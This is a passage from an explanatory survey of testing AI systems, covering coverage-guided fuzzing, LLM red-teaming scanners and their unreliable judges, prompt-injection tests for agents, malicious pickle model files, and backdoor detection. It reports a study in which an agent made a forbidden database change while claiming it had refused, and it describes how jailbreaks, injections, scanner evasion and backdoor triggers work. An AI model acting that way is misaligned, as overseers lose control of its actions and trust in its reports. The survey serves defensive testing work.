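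TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena and colleagues released in 2018, is the tool most like an ordinary fuzzer. It keeps a queue of inputs and changes them at random. To measure coverage, it records a list of activations for each input and treats the input as new if the whole list is far enough from every list already stored. Its developers used it to look for two kinds of fault that an oracle can detect without labels.

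TensorFuzz found two kinds of fault in neural networks. The first was a numerical error, where a calculation returns "not a number", for instance after dividing zero by zero. Like a crash, this is a fault whatever the right label is. TensorFuzz found such errors in a digit classifier in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten. Its developers had deliberately written part of that classifier in a numerically unstable way, so the test doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice. The second fault was a change in behaviour after compression. The developers stored a network's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and looked for images that the two versions labelled differently. The versions agreed on the whole original test set, but TensorFuzz produced a disagreement from 70% of the images it started with, while random search produced none.

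### Does higher coverage find more faults?

TensorFuzz's comparisons with random search support coverage guidance, but they involve one small task and an unusual measure of coverage. The evidence on neuron coverage itself is less favourable, beginning with DeepXplore's own tests. Pei and colleagues ran the tool three times with the coverage term and three times without it:

| Run | Disagreements without coverage | Disagreements with coverage | Average change to image without coverage | Average change to image with coverage |
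|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

Seeking coverage reduced the number of disagreements by about 12% overall. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because a tester can make hundreds of near-copies of one failing image and learn nothing new from them. They use the last two columns to measure diversity, but these columns show how far the generated images moved from their seeds, and images can move far from their seeds while still resembling one another.

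Coverage works for ordinary programs because a faulty line can't cause a crash until some input runs it. A test must therefore reach new code to find the bugs in it, though reaching the code may not be enough. In a neural network, a test can find a fault without covering any new neurons. A wrong label comes from a combination of activations, and a new combination can consist entirely of neurons that earlier tests have covered. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both gives complete coverage, even though nobody has tested a vehicle alone, a stop sign alone or an empty road.

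Within two years of DeepXplore, researchers began to doubt that neuron coverage was a good guide to finding faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports that undiscovered faults remained after coverage reached 100%. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by the adversarial search that ran alongside it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examines a finding by Yan and colleagues that generating tests for coverage was less effective than a plain gradient method.

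Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of the early tests. They modified two standard attacks, PGD and one by Carlini and Wagner, by adding a term that rewarded spreading activation evenly across a layer. By varying the term's weight, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage, containing more than 200,000 images. They calculated the correlation between coverage and attack success for 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The correlation could change sign between two similar digit classifiers. Under one attack and threshold, it was −0.23 for a network with five layers and 0.76 for one with ten.

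As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of that decline would be expected in any search with two goals, since effort spent on activating neurons isn't spent on fooling the network. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a search goal than against measuring it. The researchers likewise say they don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against making it the objective.

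Raising neuron coverage also had side effects. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered a set of images containing equal numbers of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of them "8", because even unaltered images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons. When the researchers ran DeepXplore and DeepTest on road scenes, many of the resulting images were completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer from a white image, so a changed answer on one shouldn't count as a fault. The thousands of errors reported for these two tools may include errors of this kind.

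### Language models

Most of this work used small image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models they tested, which include BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, are several years old and much smaller than today's leading ones. Coverage measures need access to every activation, and the more elaborate ones require too much computation as networks grow.

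One experiment separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of adding more inputs. It used 5,000 sentences that a model classified correctly and two altered versions of that set. Small edits to characters or words left the model's answer unchanged in the noisy version, while similar edits made it wrong in the erroneous version. If coverage reflects faults, adding the erroneous sentences to the original set should raise coverage much more than adding the noisy ones.

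Sentences that caused errors raised coverage only slightly more than noisy sentences did. In models that generate text one word at a time, noisy sentences raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and erroneous ones raised it by 22.1. The paper's abstract puts the average extra coverage from errors, across all models and measures, at 0.32%, and one passage of the text puts it at 0.28%, while the values in its table average about 0.23 percentage points. Repeated runs suggest that the difference is real for many of the measures, but it is too small for a tester to use, since almost any new sentence raises coverage by nearly as much as one that causes an error.

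Another experiment used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer produced 10,000 altered sentences from 1,000 originals by swapping synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The table shows how many of the altered sentences changed a classifier's answer.

| Guidance | Adversarial sentences out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
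| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The success rate rose from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or about 29% more adversarial sentences. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, which is right if it means percentage points, but its introduction gives 3.35%, which can't be derived from the results. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 sentences. On translation and summarisation, all three measures together reduced a standard quality score by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

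The comparison may favour the guided fuzzer. It returns promising sentences to the queue and alters them again, so a sentence can be edited several times, whereas the random method seems to have altered only the original sentences. Repeated edits are more likely to change a sentence's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct. Measuring coverage also took about 265 seconds for the combined measures on classification and more than two hours on the generation tasks. Ren and colleagues don't report how many extra sentences the random method could have tried in that time.

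### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage might also reveal repetition in a test set. A set full of near-identical inputs is a poor one even if every input causes an error. Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of sentences with two sets that they had padded with slightly altered copies of a small sample. On classification tasks, coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. When the sets differed in the balance between categories, it ranked them correctly in 30 of 33 cases. A developer who can label only some of a large collection could use coverage to choose a varied selection.

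The strength of the evidence from the 26 cases depends on whether the expected order was right. Ren and colleagues took that order from a 2023 study of image classifiers, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues dispute it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). They built padded sets from 100 images each and compared the activations with those of a full test set. The activations were very close when they chose the 100 images at random, but the difference was nearly 200 times as large when they took all 100 from one cluster of similar images. Padding therefore doesn't always make a set less varied, as measured by the network's activations. Kim and colleagues also describe a simpler measure of variety, which groups the inputs into clusters and counts how many a test set reaches. For one standard set of photographs, 40 images were enough to represent all the clusters.

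Their main target is Neural Coverage, which the 2023 study introduced. It uses variance, a measure of how widely a neuron's activations spread around their average. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set appears to cover less. The measure's designers tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, the final value is 62.5, and if they come last, it is 100. On real networks, shuffling the same images changed the result by up to 10.42%.

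Kim and colleagues argue that adding tests should never reduce coverage, that the order of the tests shouldn't affect it, and that it should have a known maximum so testers can decide when to stop. Plain neuron coverage meets all three conditions, but that doesn't make it good at finding faults. To test for that, they recommend planting mistakes in a network's training code or settings and checking which measures give higher scores to the test sets that expose them. Most studies have counted only adversarial examples as faults, and no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet.

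### Fuzzing the libraries underneath

Neural-network libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are ordinary software, with thousands of functions for operations like multiplying matrices. A function that crashes on a strange input has a bug, regardless of which network calls it. A fuzzer can also run the same operation on a computer's main processor and its graphics chip and compare the answers, which should agree apart from small rounding differences.

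Valid calls are hard to produce because a random argument usually has the wrong type or shape, and the function rejects it. FreeFuzz, from Anjiang Wei and colleagues in 2022, collected working calls to 1,158 functions by running code from the libraries' documentation, their developers' tests and publicly available models. It then changed the arguments in those calls to produce new ones.

TitanFuzz, from Yinlin Deng and colleagues in 2023, uses a language model to write short programs that call a given function, then uses a second model to rewrite parts of them. These programs can combine functions in ways that no existing code does. FuzzGPT, from the same group, gives a language model programs that triggered past bugs and has it write similar ones.

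| Tool | Bugs found in PyTorch and TensorFlow | Confirmed as previously unknown |
|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 49 | 38 |
| TitanFuzz | 65 | 41 |
| FuzzGPT | 76 | 49 |

FUTURE, a later tool from Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, uses past bugs in established libraries to test newer ones such as Apple's MLX and Huawei's MindSpore. It found 148 bugs, 142 of them previously unknown.

These counts are far smaller than DeepXplore's thousands of disagreements, but each bug that a library's developers have confirmed is a specific fault they can fix in its code. A fix benefits everyone who uses the library, though it won't stop a classifier from misreading a stop sign.

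Crashes reveal only some of a library's bugs, since a function can also return a wrong answer without crashing. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 of the short programs that connect OSS-Fuzz to the software it tests and found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone. They had language models add metamorphic checks, the same kind of oracle that DeepTest uses for steering. These checks can be much stricter for ordinary software than for steering. For example, a file that is losslessly compressed and then decompressed must match the original byte for byte, so the tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance.

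The language models used ten existing test programs to write new ones, of which 6,228, about half, were valid. After three hours of fuzzing each, the new programs had reached 18.7% more of the paths through the code on average and triggered 1,528 distinct crashes. The crash count isn't comparable with the confirmed bug counts above, because several crashes can share one cause and a badly written check can raise a false alarm.

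## How do scanners test a language-model application?

A company that wants a customer-service assistant usually takes an existing language model, adds its own instructions and connects the model to its documents or other software. The resulting application can fail without crashing, for example by revealing a customer's data or agreeing to write malware. A scanner sends the application prompts meant to provoke such failures and checks the answers. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their scanner, garak, with Nmap, a much older tool that maps a network by sending packets to it and analysing the replies.

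NVIDIA now maintains garak. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for security specialists who want to script their own attacks, and *PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's team had used it in more than 100 operations. Promptfoo reads its tests from a configuration file and can run in a build pipeline. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo. All three scanners had new releases in September or October 2026, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), while most of the image-attack libraries look dormant.

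### One probe from start to finish

One of garak's probes tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. Programmers often install whatever packages a model's code mentions, so an attacker who registers an invented name can get malicious code onto their machines. The test has four steps, which other scanners share under various names:

1. The probe supplies the prompts, in this case requests for help with programming.
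2. A connector sends each prompt to the system under test and collects the answer. garak has connectors for the main model providers and can also call any web service or Python function.
3. A judge marks the answer. Here it looks up the package names from the model's code in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. If a name isn't there, the judge records a hit.
4. The report stores every prompt, answer and verdict, with the hits in a separate log. A summary page lists the probes with the most hits first.

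If the probe sends 200 prompts and the judge records 6 hits, the attack success rate is 3%. The PyPI lookup is an unusually good test oracle, but it misses an invented name that an attacker has already registered, because the judge finds a package and passes the answer.

The connector can link the scanner to the bare model or to the finished application. The results can differ because the application adds its own instructions and perhaps a filter.

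### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Most of garak's probes send a fixed list of prompts, so a developer can run the same list before and after a change and compare the results. But the scan misses anything that isn't on the list. Derczynski and colleagues say that a set plan can make an audit brittle, and that defenders may work to score well on known attacks without becoming safer against new ones. garak can also vary its prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them, which helps a little.

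Another approach is to have a language model write the probes. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) was an early example, modelled on AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary software. It starts from human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and generates new ones. PyRIT can hold a conversation in which an attacking model reads each answer before writing the next message. After each answer, a judge decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Giskard starts with a description of the application. One model turns the description into requirements, and another writes prompts to test them.

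An operator has to configure all of these tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts them with newer agents that take a goal in plain language and run the test themselves.

An adaptive attacker can find weaknesses specific to one application, but it sends different prompts in each run. If the attack success rate falls from 8% to 5%, the application may have improved, or the attacker's prompts may have been less effective. A team can make its tests both somewhat repeatable and somewhat specific to the application by adding every successful prompt to a fixed list.

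### Why two runs differ

Even a fixed list of prompts can give different results on the same model. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one run and compliance in the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which word that is when two are almost equally probable.

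Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got different verdicts in different runs. At temperature 0 alone, the share was 5% to 12%. For one model, the verdict changed on 81 requests at temperature 0, and for at least 9 of these the only cause was the judge's inconsistency.

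The instability was concentrated in unclear cases. On one model, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the requests about self-harm were. None of these requests used a jailbreak, so the figures are weak evidence of how consistently an attack works.

The number of tries needed to find a failure follows from its frequency. If a prompt causes a failure with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tries is

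1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure that occurs in 2% of tries has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of appearing at least once in ten tries and a 95% chance in 150.

| Failure rate per try | Seen in 10 tries | Seen in 150 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 2% | 18% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 2,995 |

A 2% failure rate matters in a busy application. If 10,000 users a day send such a prompt, about 200 of them get the bad answer, and an attacker can keep trying. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, argues for automation partly because testing at scale lets a team estimate how likely a failure is.

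The formula assumes that the tries are independent. At temperature 0, most repeats produce the same answer and so add little. A tester should use the settings that customers will get. Repeats also leave fewer calls for different prompts. With 1,500 calls, a tester can try ten prompts 150 times each or 1,500 prompts once each, and the second plan will miss most of the rare failures on any particular prompt.

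### How often is the judge wrong?

Some judges search for fixed strings, such as phrases typical of refusals. Others are language models with written instructions on what counts as a successful attack. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) is an early hands-on comparison of four scanners: garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each scanner counted as successful.

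| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Command R was the easiest model to attack in tests with three of the scanners. In PyRIT's tests, it was about as easy to attack as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and Mistral Small was the weakest. Each scanner used its own prompts and judge, so these figures can't show whether the prompts or the judges caused the disagreement.

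Brokman and colleagues labelled more than a thousand answers by hand to check the judges separately. All four scanners made errors, and in the worst case garak misjudged 37% of successful attacks. One string-matching judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it while agreeing to produce unethical content. Judges that use language models made different mistakes. For example, Giskard generated a requirement that an assistant offer users a way to report problems, and its judge then failed a good refusal for not offering one.

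In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the judge. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 answers. They marked each answer twice, once with garak's default judges, which mostly match strings, and once with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two marks differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

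A third model, GPT-5.2, supplied reference verdicts for those 22 categories. Measured against them, the default judges were right 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%. The reference verdicts matched a person's on 93% of a sample of 200. In the category for misleading claims, garak's default judge was right on only 2% of answers. The default judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, and replacing only the worst default judges raised overall accuracy to 88.6% and added $1.66 to the cost of each scan. Erez and colleagues tested garak 0.13.2, and the tool has since reached 0.17.1, so some of these judges may have improved.

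The results look much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, all of which an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. Taking a vote among judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

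The study left out everything that the first judge had passed, including the plain refusals that are easy to mark, so it doesn't show that judges are wrong about half of all answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show how much difference the easy cases make. They applied eight judges to 1,040 answers from two models. All eight judges rejected 918 answers and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 attacks that a human annotator counted as successful. A judge can therefore agree with people on most answers and still be unreliable on those that determine the attack success rate.

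In the human labels, that rate was 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to show which model is safer. One judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look less safe. The second judge flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. All eight judges agreed on which of two attacks was stronger, and the gap there was at least 58 percentage points. Rankings based on large differences seem to hold whichever judge is used, but those based on a few points may not.

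Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. A model that answers a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story about pirates has arguably complied, but the story is unlikely to deceive anyone. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing and found that 30% didn't define harm. They recommend publishing the definition, the judge's instructions and the cutoff score. When they raised the cutoff for a successful attack from 3 out of 5 to 5, the success rate computed from one judge's scores fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

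Repeated tries also make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, then over the 150 tries needed to find a failure that occurs 2% of the time, it has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm on an application that never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack that samples up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate of any tested before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterward. Somebody should read the flagged answers before reporting them as failures.

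### Reading a clean report

If a reliable judge finds no failures in 150 tries of a prompt, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the prompt's failure rate is below about 2%. With only ten tries and no failures, the tester can say only that the rate is below 26%. If the judge detects just half of the real failures, a prompt that fails 2% of the time is flagged in 1% of tries, so the tester needs about 300 tries with no flags to rule out a 2% failure rate.

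A clean result can also come from a fault in the scan. *Agentic Security* (2026) cites a bug report that PyRIT counted answers it couldn't score as failed attacks. This error would make the scan undercount successful jailbreaks, so testers should check how many answers the judge scored.

Even with enough tries and a good judge, a scan's result applies only to the prompts it used and the version of the application it tested. A clean result is good evidence that a change hasn't brought back a known problem, but weak evidence that the application would withstand an attacker who studies it and writes new prompts. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, sets out eight phases for a full test, including planning, mapping the places where an attacker could get in, and assessing the damage. A scanner does part of that work, but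 a person still has to decide what the application must never do.

### Agents that use tools

An agent is a language-model application that can take actions such as sending email, editing files or changing database records. Prompt injection is the main risk, because an agent reads web pages and emails written by outsiders, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions in them apart from instructions from its user.

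A scanner can test an agent for prompt injection in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. The tester hides a harmless instruction in a document, such as a request to create a file with a particular name, and asks the agent to summarise the document. The judge then checks whether the file exists, so no one has to interpret the agent's answer or decide how harmful it was. The tester should also check that the summary is usable, since an agent that does nothing would pass the file check. Agent Security Index lists AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, as a benchmark for prompt injection in agents.

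Checking an agent's actions can reveal failures that don't appear in its own account. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run. One task required the agent to wait for a board's approval before making a change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change while declaring that it had refused, so a judge that read only the transcript would have marked those 12 runs as safe. The tasks tested for damaging mistakes during office work, but checking actions this way also works for injection.

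The comparison has to cover the whole database. The simulated software's own checks covered only the fields relevant to the task. Across the released results, they passed 21 of 58 damaging runs of the approval task because the agent had altered something else, such as a description or a work note. A database comparison can also miss harm, since an agent can leak private information in its answer without changing any records.

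Agents also vary between runs. No combination of model and task in Khurdi's study caused damage every time. Among the 13 combinations that caused damage at least once in the main sample, an average of 80% of runs caused none. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester needs about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce occasional damage, so the results don't measure how common it is in real use. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), another benchmark for agents, also found more failing cases for every model as it repeated the tests, many of them within the first few repeats.

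Other scanners read an agent's files without running the agent. Many agents load "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular job. Skills are often written by strangers, and an attacker can hide an injection in one. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compares scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent that look for these injections. It counts a scan that breaks down as a missed injection, and it checks whether a scanner's warning concerns the planted text or something unrelated in the same file. Without this check, a scanner that flagged every skill would get a perfect detection rate.

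## How are model files and weights checked before they are used?

Many developers download trained models from public hubs, where anyone can upload files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file from a backdoor in the weights. Malicious code can run on the developer's computer as soon as the model loads. A backdoor in the weights adds no code, and the model behaves normally until somebody sends it the trigger. Scanners for malicious code work much like ordinary vulnerability scanners, comparing a file's contents with a list, but no such list exists for weights.

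### Files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch and many other machine-learning libraries use it to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python follows them in order, adding intermediate results to the top of a stack and taking them off as needed. Most instructions are harmless, such as putting a number on the stack. But one type imports any Python function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the stack.

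Libraries use the function calls in pickle files for legitimate purposes. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of a pickle file that calls a function to read the model's weights from a second file. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file may call, so an attacker can choose one that passes commands to the operating system. These commands run while the file loads, before the developer has used the model. Researchers have found files on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

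Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file stores the weights as plain data and has no instruction for calling a function, so loading it can't run an attacker's code. Independent auditors have reviewed the format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a Hugging Face tool that automatically converts PyTorch models to safetensors. The developer still needs software to run the model, and a repository that offers safetensors often keeps a pickle copy for older programs.

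In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The studies cover different sets of repositories, but the gap suggests that new models are moving to safer formats. Some of the remaining pickle files are very popular, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

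Known malicious model files are rare. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search of about 760,000 models that found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 8,400, and another of 12,793 models that found 14, or about one in 900. The true numbers could be higher because each search counted only the models its detector caught.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the names of the functions they import. ModelScan flags only functions on a blocklist of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags any function that isn't on an allowlist of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods. Qin and colleagues tested all three, along with their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

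| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read. The first three scanners all failed to read seven of the malicious files, and the table doesn't count those as misses. A developer should therefore treat an unfinished scan as a warning.

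If one file in 8,400 is malicious, a hub that scans 10,000 files will receive about one malicious file. At the rates in the table, PickleScan would flag nearly 2,900 harmless files, ModelScan about 490 and DITTO about 70. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their Hugging Face sample that the hub had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious.

Most of those 21 files were image-recognition models that used Python's getattr function, which looks up part of an object by name. Attackers use getattr too, so its presence alone doesn't show whether a file is dangerous. DITTO imitates the loading process but puts a placeholder wherever the file would import or call a function that isn't on DITTO's allowlist. It records how the file uses each placeholder, and a language model judges whether this looks like normal loading. The scan takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2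 for the others.

DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could try prompt injection by placing text meant for the language model inside the file. DITTO passed the one such test that Qin and colleagues describe, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

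A restricted loader checks functions against an allowlist as the model loads and stops at any that isn't listed. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a file this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models still work.

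PickleBall creates an allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code to find which functions its models need, then permits only those. In tests on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, PickleBall and PyTorch's loader both stopped every malicious file. PyTorch's loader also rejected 95 harmless files (37.7%), while PickleBall rejected 51 (20.2%). Most of the harmless files PickleBall rejected came from one image-recognition library, where it loaded only 15 of 51 models, though PyTorch's loader loaded none. ModelScan missed 9 of the malicious files. Another scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40, partly because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

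These tests don't measure how well a tool would do against an attacker who has studied it. One attack by Pradhan and colleagues had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which had stopped every malicious file in the PickleBall tests a year earlier. Converting a model to safetensors avoids relying on scanners or restricted loaders, provided the conversion is done on an isolated machine, since the converter may have to load the pickle file first.

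### Signatures and component lists

A digital signature lets a developer check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint. The publisher then signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify the signature. A model with many files needs only one signature, on a list of all their fingerprints.

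A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, and an honest publisher can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. The developer also has to know whose key to expect, because attackers sometimes publish models under names that resemble well-known ones.

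A component list, or bill of materials, records what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. Two common formats for software component lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If somebody later discovers that a dataset was poisoned or a library has a vulnerability, a company can search its lists for the models affected. But the list is the publisher's own account and may be incomplete, and a signature on it would show only who wrote it. Even an accurate list doesn't show whether the datasets contain harmful examples, which has to be checked separately.

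Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend checking where a model came from, but only as one of several safeguards. They consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it relies on. A developer who can't trust a model's history has to look for backdoors in the model itself.

### Reconstructing a trigger

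An attacker could train a traffic-sign classifier to label a picture "speed limit" whenever a small white square appears in the corner. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed searching for such a pattern. The method assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that any image can be altered to get the attacker's chosen label with a much smaller change than it would need to get any other label.

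The tester needs the model's weights and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. For each possible label t, the tool looks for one pattern that makes the model assign t to nearly all of them. The pattern has two parts, the colours Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly those colours cover each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

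and the tool searches for the m and Δ that

minimise L(θ, x′, t) + λ · |m|, averaged over the clean images.

The first term is small when the model outputs t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the search favours patterns that cover little of the image. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the tool adjusts it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. Like PGD, the search uses gradients, but it looks for a single pattern to apply to all the images.

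The tool then compares the sizes of the patterns. Suppose a model has five labels whose patterns have sizes 15, 60, 80, 100 and 130. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 65, 20, 0, 20 and 50. The median of those distances is 20. Multiplying by 1.4826, a standard correction, gives 29.7 as the typical spread. The smallest pattern is 65 below the median, so its anomaly index is 65 / 29.7, or about 2.2. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose pattern is unusually small and has an index above 2, so it would flag this one.

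Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and a clean version of each. The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. In four of the models, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly similar. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere and was much smaller, but still activated the backdoor.

The tool also flagged labels that the attacker hadn't targeted, including 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. A full search of that model took 5.2 hours, because the tool had to find a pattern for every label. A faster version, which ran the full search only on the most suspicious labels and a random sample of others, took 1.3 hours. The method depends on the trigger being small. All the triggers in these tests covered about 1% to 7% of the image, and the tool might miss one spread over the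 whole image.

### What TrojAI found

In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a much larger test of backdoor detectors. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams hadn't seen. The programme started with detection and expanded in 2022 to removing backdoors and to more kinds of model. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

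Two approaches to detecting backdoors did best in the competition. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It's fast and worked well on small models when the team had others to compare them with, but the signs of a backdoor were too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting a method from one to the other took substantial work.

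TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural" trojans. If nearly every training photograph of a cow shows grass, for example, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit that shortcut without having planted it. This makes false positives harder to interpret, since a detector that flags a clean model may have found a real weakness. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the extra labels Neural Cleanse flagged were easier to attack than the rest.

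### Scanning language models

Trigger inversion is much harder for language models than for classifiers. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a classifier has a fixed set of labels to check, while a language model can produce an enormous number of answers. There are also too many possible triggers to try one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

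Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by getting the model to reveal what it learned from the poisoned data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights and works in four steps:

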